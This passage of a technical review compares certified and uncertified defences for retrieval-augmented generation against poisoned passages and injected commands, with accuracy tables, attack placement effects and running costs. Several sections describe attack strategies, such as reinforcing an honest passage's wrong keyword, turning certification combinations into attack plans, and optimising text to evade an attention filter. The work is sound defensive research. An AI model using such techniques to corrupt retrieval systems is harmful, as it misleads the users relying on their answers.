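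ReliabilityRAG loses much less, because it puts the full text of the selected passages into the final prompt. With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, it scored 66% on Natural Questions and 80.1 on biographies, each within a point of ordinary RAG. With Mistral on RealtimeQA it scored 70%, six points above ordinary RAG, probably because it also drops irrelevant passages. In exchange, its theorems cover only which passages it selects, not the answer.

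### Larger groups and questions that need several passages

Reading passages in groups recovers some of the accuracy that RobustRAG loses. The token-by-token version lowered Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA by seven points, and Xiang and colleagues eliminated this loss by setting the group size ω to 3. But certified accuracy fell gradually as the groups grew.

With majority voting, reading passages in larger groups leaves fewer votes to outweigh errors. Suppose an attacker injects one of ten retrieved passages, and the certificate requires a lead of two votes. If the system reads each passage separately, nine uncorrupted votes remain, and a six-to-three split still gives a sufficient lead. If it reads them in groups of three, only three uncorrupted votes remain, so one wrong vote reduces the lead to at most one and the certificate fails. Retrieving more passages does not force a trade-off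 between clean and certified accuracy. Both improved as Xiang and colleagues raised k, the number of passages retrieved, from 2 to 20, although the gains shrank after ten because lower-ranked passages add little.

Multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one passage, are harder. For example, answering where a film's director was born may require one passage that names the director and another that gives the director's birthplace. If these two passages are at random positions among ten, they fall into the same group 11% of the time with groups of two, 20% with groups of three and 29% with groups of four.

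Even then, only one group can produce the answer, while a certificate against one corrupted passage needs at least two such groups. Larger groups can therefore restore the clean answer but not the guarantee, unless each fact has several sources and more than one group contains a source for every fact. Any defence that relies on the passages alone has the same limit.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question, which gives each part its own search results and vote. With two parts, the full question has a certificate only if both parts do. If 38% of the parts had a certificate and the two were independent, only 14% of the full questions would have one.

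There is little direct evidence on multi-hop questions. *Through the Stealth Lens* argues that isolation fails on such questions and supports this with a test on HotpotQA, in which fewer attacks succeeded against the paper's own filter than against RobustRAG's keyword version. Attack success is an odd measure of this failure, since a system that cannot combine two passages will lose accuracy without necessarily giving the attacker's answer.

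### Certified accuracy and the model's memory

Corrupted passages can't affect a model that retrieves nothing, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy for any corruption budget. A certified RAG system's guarantee is useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than this no-retrieval baseline. The next table compares the baseline with the best certified result that Xiang and colleagues report for one injected passage.

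| Test | Mistral: memory / certified | Llama-2: memory / certified | GPT-3.5: memory / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 8 / 38 | 2 / 34 | 2 / 37.8 |
| Natural Questions | 30 / 29 | 10 / 36 | 24.6 / 37 |
| Biographies | 59.4 / 51.2 | 19.6 / 46.4 | 12.6 / 24 |

The certificate is clearly worth having on recent news, because the models can answer very few of those questions from memory. On Natural Questions, Mistral scores 30% from memory, while the two versions guarantee 26% and 29%, a difference too small to matter with 100 questions. On biographies, Mistral's score from memory is higher than every certified score.

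The baselines against which the certificates are compared are probably too low. The prompts instructed the model to reply "I don't know" unless it was confident, and that reply loses points in these tests. GPT-3.5's score of 12.6 on biographies, far below that of the much smaller Mistral, probably reflects frequent refusals. Prompting for a best guess would probably have raised the baselines.

Operators also care about accuracy when there is no attack, and the comparison looks different then. On Natural Questions, the keyword version of RobustRAG with Mistral scored 61% on clean passages, twice the model's score of about 30% from memory. If an attacker achieves the worst possible result on a random share of the questions, RobustRAG's average accuracy in percent is at least 61 minus 35 times that share. This stays above 30% until the attacker has reached 89% of the questions. An attacker who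 could pick out exactly the vulnerable questions would need to reach only 31% of all questions to bring accuracy down to 30%.

Retrieval helps less with biographies. With Mistral, the more robust token-by-token setting (η = 4) scored 63.4 on clean passages and guaranteed at least 51.2 under attack, compared with 59.4 without retrieval. By the same calculation for random attacks, the guaranteed average falls below the no-retrieval score once a third of the biographies are attacked.

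Certification therefore adds most when the answers are too recent, too obscure or too private for the model to have learned them. A newer model that has learned more will raise the baseline on long-established facts but not on very recent news.

### How many passages contain the answer

Certificates also depend on having enough evidence. In Shen and colleagues' data, the correct answer appeared word for word in only 26% of passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, or about two or three passages in a list of ten.

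A question can withstand k' injected passages only if at least k' + 1 of the remaining honest passages are useful. If useful passages occurred independently at these average rates, the following shares of questions would meet this condition.

| Corruption budget k' (of 10) | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 82% | 53% |
| 2 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% | 3% |

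Real results fall less steeply. On the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, majority voting certified more than 50% of the questions against three injected passages, so for those questions, four or more of the top seven passages led Mistral to the right option. Useful passages must be concentrated on some questions and scarce on others, or the model must often recognise an answer that a passage does not state word for word, which the answer options make easier. The ceiling therefore differs between questions and is hard to infer from an average.

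The keyword version suffers more than voting when few passages yield answers. On short questions, a keyword survives if it appears in three isolated answers or in 20% of them, whichever is lower. When only five passages yield an answer, 20% is a single answer, so every keyword survives, including the attacker's. Certification against one injected passage therefore requires at least five honest passages that yield answers, whereas voting can need only two. The paper's appendix gives the share as 30% for the same certified figures, which would lower the requirement from five to three.

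### Certified and attacked accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tried two attacks, an injected command and a false text in the style of PoisonedRAG. The next table gives each system's clean accuracy, along with its certified accuracy and the lower of its two attacked accuracies when one passage in ten is corrupted.

| System | RealtimeQA: certified / attacked / clean | Natural Questions: certified / attacked / clean |
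|---|---|---|
| Mistral, keywords | 38 / 72 / 71 | 26 / 62 / 61 |
| Mistral, token by token | 37 / 56 / 62 | 29 / 63 / 62 |
| Llama-2, keywords | 34 / 64 / 64 | 31 / 55 / 56 |
| Llama-2, token by token | 31 / 59 / 61 | 36 / 51 / 53 |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 37.8 / 51.6 / 56.4 | 37 / 52.6 / 54.2 |

Neither attack lowered any of these accuracies by more than six points, yet the certified accuracies are 14 to 36 points below those measured under attack. Either the proofs are too pessimistic or the attacks were too weak, and there are reasons to suspect both.

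The attacks did not target the way RobustRAG combines answers. GPT-4 chose the false answers, which honest passages may never mention, so a word like "Fuji" usually appears in the answer from only one passage and falls below the threshold. A better attacker would reinforce a mistake that an honest passage already introduces. If ten passages yield answers and one honest passage wrongly suggests K2, a corrupted passage that also gives K2 raises the count to two, enough for the keyword to reach the final prompt alongside "Everest".

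The proofs are also pessimistic in places, because both certification procedures give up on some questions that may be safe.

Researchers could use the certification itself to distinguish between the two explanations. For the keyword version, certification runs the model on every combination of keywords that an attacker could cause, and a combination that produces a wrong answer is also a plan for an attack. They could write a passage that commands the model to output exactly the missing keywords, then run the system. Each successful attack would expose a real weakness and lower the attacked accuracy towards the certified accuracy. Researchers would need to count separately the questions on which the certification stopped without a result, since these don't support either explanation.

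Accuracy under attack also depends heavily on how experimenters carry out the attack. Three groups tested injected commands against ordinary RAG with a Mistral-7B model, ten passages and 100 RealtimeQA questions. Xiang and colleagues repeated the malicious text ten times within the passage and measured 5% accuracy. Shen and colleagues measured 12% with the command in the last passage and 49% with it in the first. *Through the Stealth Lens* reports 52% with the command's position varied at random. Certified accuracy does not depend on the attack, although it still changes with the model and the passages.

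Accuracy alone can hide what a defence does. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on RealtimeQA with GPT-3.5, ordinary RAG and RobustRAG's keyword version both scored 51.6%, but the attacker's answer appeared in 31.6% of ordinary RAG's responses and 4.6% of RobustRAG's. The defence prevented many false answers but lost accuracy on other questions, which cancelled the gain.

### ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG under the same attacks

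Shen and colleagues ran ReliabilityRAG's main algorithm and RobustRAG's keyword version on the same ten passages. Each cell in the next table gives the results without an attack, with a command injected into the top passage, and with the command injected into the bottom passage.

| Model and test | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RealtimeQA | 64 / 49 / 12 | 56 / 53 / 55 | 70 / 68 / 60 |
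| Mistral, Natural Questions | 56.2 / 40 / 13.6 | 46.4 / 44.4 / 44 | 60 / 54.8 / 58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RealtimeQA | 77 / 49 / 64 | 71 / 68 / 70 | 76 / 70 / 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 66.6 / 31.2 / 41 | 60.4 / 57.6 / 59.4 | 66 / 59.6 / 65.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, biographies | 81 / 65.6 / 9.8 | 61.2 / 60.4 / 61.4 | 80.1 / 77.9 / 79 |

ReliabilityRAG has the higher accuracy in every row, but much of its lead exists even without an attack. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, a command in the top passage lowered ReliabilityRAG's accuracy by 6.4 points and RobustRAG's by 2.8. The biography comparison also leaves out RobustRAG's token-by-token version, which scored higher than the keyword version in the original tests.

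Attacking the bottom passage usually harms ReliabilityRAG less than attacking the top one, as expected from its use of rank. Mistral on RealtimeQA is an exception, with accuracy of 60% when the bottom passage is attacked and 68% when the top one is. Shen and colleagues again attribute this to Mistral's preference for text near the end of the prompt, which implies that the corrupted passage sometimes got through the filter.

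False texts did less damage than commands, especially to the stronger model. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini with ordinary RAG scored 58.6% with a false text at the top and 63.6% with one at the bottom. RobustRAG scored 58% and 58.8% in the same tests, so for this model and attack, its protection did not make up for the accuracy it loses on clean passages. ReliabilityRAG scored 64.2% and 65.8%.

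In another test, Shen and colleagues used the altered lists in which every honest passage contained the answer, and corrupted up to four of the ten passages, starting from the bottom. With four corrupted, Mistral scored about 52% on RealtimeQA with ReliabilityRAG and about 26% with RobustRAG's keyword method.

Both figures need careful interpretation. There were six relevant honest passages and four corrupted ones, so a perfect contradiction detector would have removed all four corrupted passages and left the model only passages containing the answer. The score of 52% suggests that this often did not happen. For RobustRAG, four passages carrying the same command give the false keyword a count of four, which is enough to pass the default threshold on short questions because that threshold is never above three. Higher thresholds improve RobustRAG's certified accuracy against several corrupted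 passages, so an operator who expected four would not use the default.

### Defences without a certificate

Some uncertified methods fail badly because their designers were addressing noisy passages rather than attackers. AstuteRAG has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge, and InstructRAG has it explain which passages are relevant before answering. In Shen and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.2-3B, both scored 66% on clean RealtimeQA passages. An injected command in the top passage cut their scores to 3% and 7%, far below ordinary RAG's 48%.

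*Through the Stealth Lens* introduces a defence called the Attention-Variance Filter. Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that roughly indicate how much each piece of the input influences each word of the output. The filter adds up the weights that link the response to each passage. If the totals are very uneven, it removes the passage with the largest total and checks again. In the tests with one corrupted passage in ten, it could remove at most one passage.

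With Mistral on RealtimeQA, the filter scored 57% to 65% under the two attacks, compared with 54% to 55% for RobustRAG's keyword version. The filter's largest advantages in the paper, up to 23 points without an attack and about 20 under attack, come from multiple-choice questions. For these, the researchers tested the keyword and token-by-token versions of RobustRAG, although its designers use a majority vote. In the original tests, the vote scored 81% with Mistral on clean passages and guaranteed 71% against any single injected passage. That guarantee is about as high as the filter's measured accuracy of 70% to 77% against two particular attacks.

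The researchers also attacked their own filter, using optimisation methods to search for wording that makes the model give the false answer while keeping the attention totals even. These attacks succeeded on up to 35% of questions, though the researchers tested only 20 questions per dataset. Each attack could take nearly three hours of computing and required access to the model's internals and the exact honest passages. The researchers consider this impractical at scale, but a certificate must hold against an attacker with this knowledge. They also note that the success rate is below the upper bound for RobustRAG. This does not show which system is more robust, because a stronger attack could raise the filter's figure, while no attack within the budget can exceed RobustRAG's bound.

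Running the filter before RobustRAG's keyword version improved accuracy and reduced attack success in all 18 settings tested. However, the certificate does not automatically carry over, because a corrupted passage can influence what the filter removes and might stay in the list while a clean passage is removed. For a majority vote with k' injected passages and a filter that removes up to k' passages, the required lead among the surviving clean passages would rise from more than k' to more than 2k'.

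*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which uses the way passages cluster to estimate how many are corrupted, then removes that many, starting with those most similar to the others. It needs no extra runs of the language model. In a test of the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, using GPT-4o and four corrupted passages for every honest one, the attacker's answer appeared in 3% of responses with RAGDefender and 84% with RobustRAG.

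This is far more corruption than RobustRAG can certify against. Each question had one passage with the answer and four irrelevant ones, so no method could guarantee a correct answer against even one corrupted passage. RAGDefender succeeds because these attackers inserted many similar texts. Its rule for single-passage questions can fail when the honest passages are the similar ones. If more than half of the passages contain most of the list's key terms, the rule treats the larger cluster as corrupted. With nine honest passages about Everest and one about Fuji, it could discard the nine honest ones.

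Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to make their passages look less alike, using two corrupted passages for each uncorrupted one on MS-MARCO. Attacks succeeded 15% of the time when they lowered the similarity between passages, 12% when they swapped in synonyms, and 8% when they paraphrased. The corresponding rates for RobustRAG were between 73% and 80%. None of these attacks tried to exploit the clustering rule by making uncorrupted passages look like the suspicious group.

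The newest models in these three sets of tests are from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Even GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to a third of the RealtimeQA questions when ordinary RAG retrieved one injected command. The distilled model, which reasons at length before answering, was hard to protect with the attention filter. On Natural Questions, injected commands succeeded 19% to 29% of the time with the filter, compared with 33% without a defence and 2% with RobustRAG's keyword method. Long reasoning may spread the attention weights over more text and hide the uneven pattern the filter relies on. If so, this weakness would matter more for current models, many of which reason this way. The argument for RobustRAG does not depend on how the model reaches each isolated answer.

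### Running time and the cost of certification

With ten passages, RobustRAG runs the model ten times, once per passage, but does not take ten times as long, because each prompt is short and a graphics processor can handle several at once. The next table gives seconds per question for Mistral-7B on one Nvidia A100 processor. The RobustRAG times come from Xiang and colleagues, and the ReliabilityRAG times come from Shen and colleagues.

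| System and task | Ordinary RAG | Defended system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, majority vote | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| RobustRAG, keywords, one worked example | 0.44 | 1.22 | 2.77 |
| RobustRAG, keywords, four worked examples | 0.46 | 1.68 | 3.65 |
| RobustRAG, token by token, one worked example | 0.44 | 0.51 | 1.16 |
| RobustRAG, token by token, four worked examples | 0.46 | 1.32 | 2.87 |
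| RobustRAG, keywords, biographies | 7.69 | 14.90 | 1.94 |
| RobustRAG, token by token, biographies | 7.69 | 9.62 | 1.25 |
| ReliabilityRAG, 10 passages | 0.17 | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| ReliabilityRAG with sampling, 50 passages | 0.25 | 1.32 | 5.3 |

The worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like. Ordinary RAG includes them once, but RobustRAG repeats them in every isolated prompt, so adding examples slows RobustRAG down more than ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues suggest training the model to work without examples, or using software that processes the repeated text only once.

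In ReliabilityRAG, the graph search takes less than a thousandth of a second with Mistral, and the contradiction checks take 0.03 to 0.04 seconds. Generating the isolated answers takes longer, at 0.27 seconds for ten passages. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for this step. That would save time, but a corrupted passage might then affect the small model and the final model differently, and the filter would check only the small model's answer.

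Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender takes 0.77 seconds on average and RobustRAG 9.55, a twelvefold difference. RAGDefender's times are almost identical for all six language models, from small local ones to GPT-4o, so they probably exclude the time spent generating the final answer. RobustRAG's times range from 2.3 to 23.4 seconds depending on the model, so they evidently include calls to it. RAGDefender is surely faster, but the comparison exaggerates the difference.

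Certification requires separate computation by the evaluator and does not slow down users. For a majority vote, it requires little beyond the isolated answers and some counting. For the keyword version, the model must answer from every combination of the keywords that an attacker could add or keep out, and fifteen of them, each present or absent, give 32,768 combinations. At 0.44 seconds per answer, running these one after another would take about four hours for a single question, although batching would shorten this. An operator who changes the model or the prompt has to repeat the certification, because the old figures apply to a different system.
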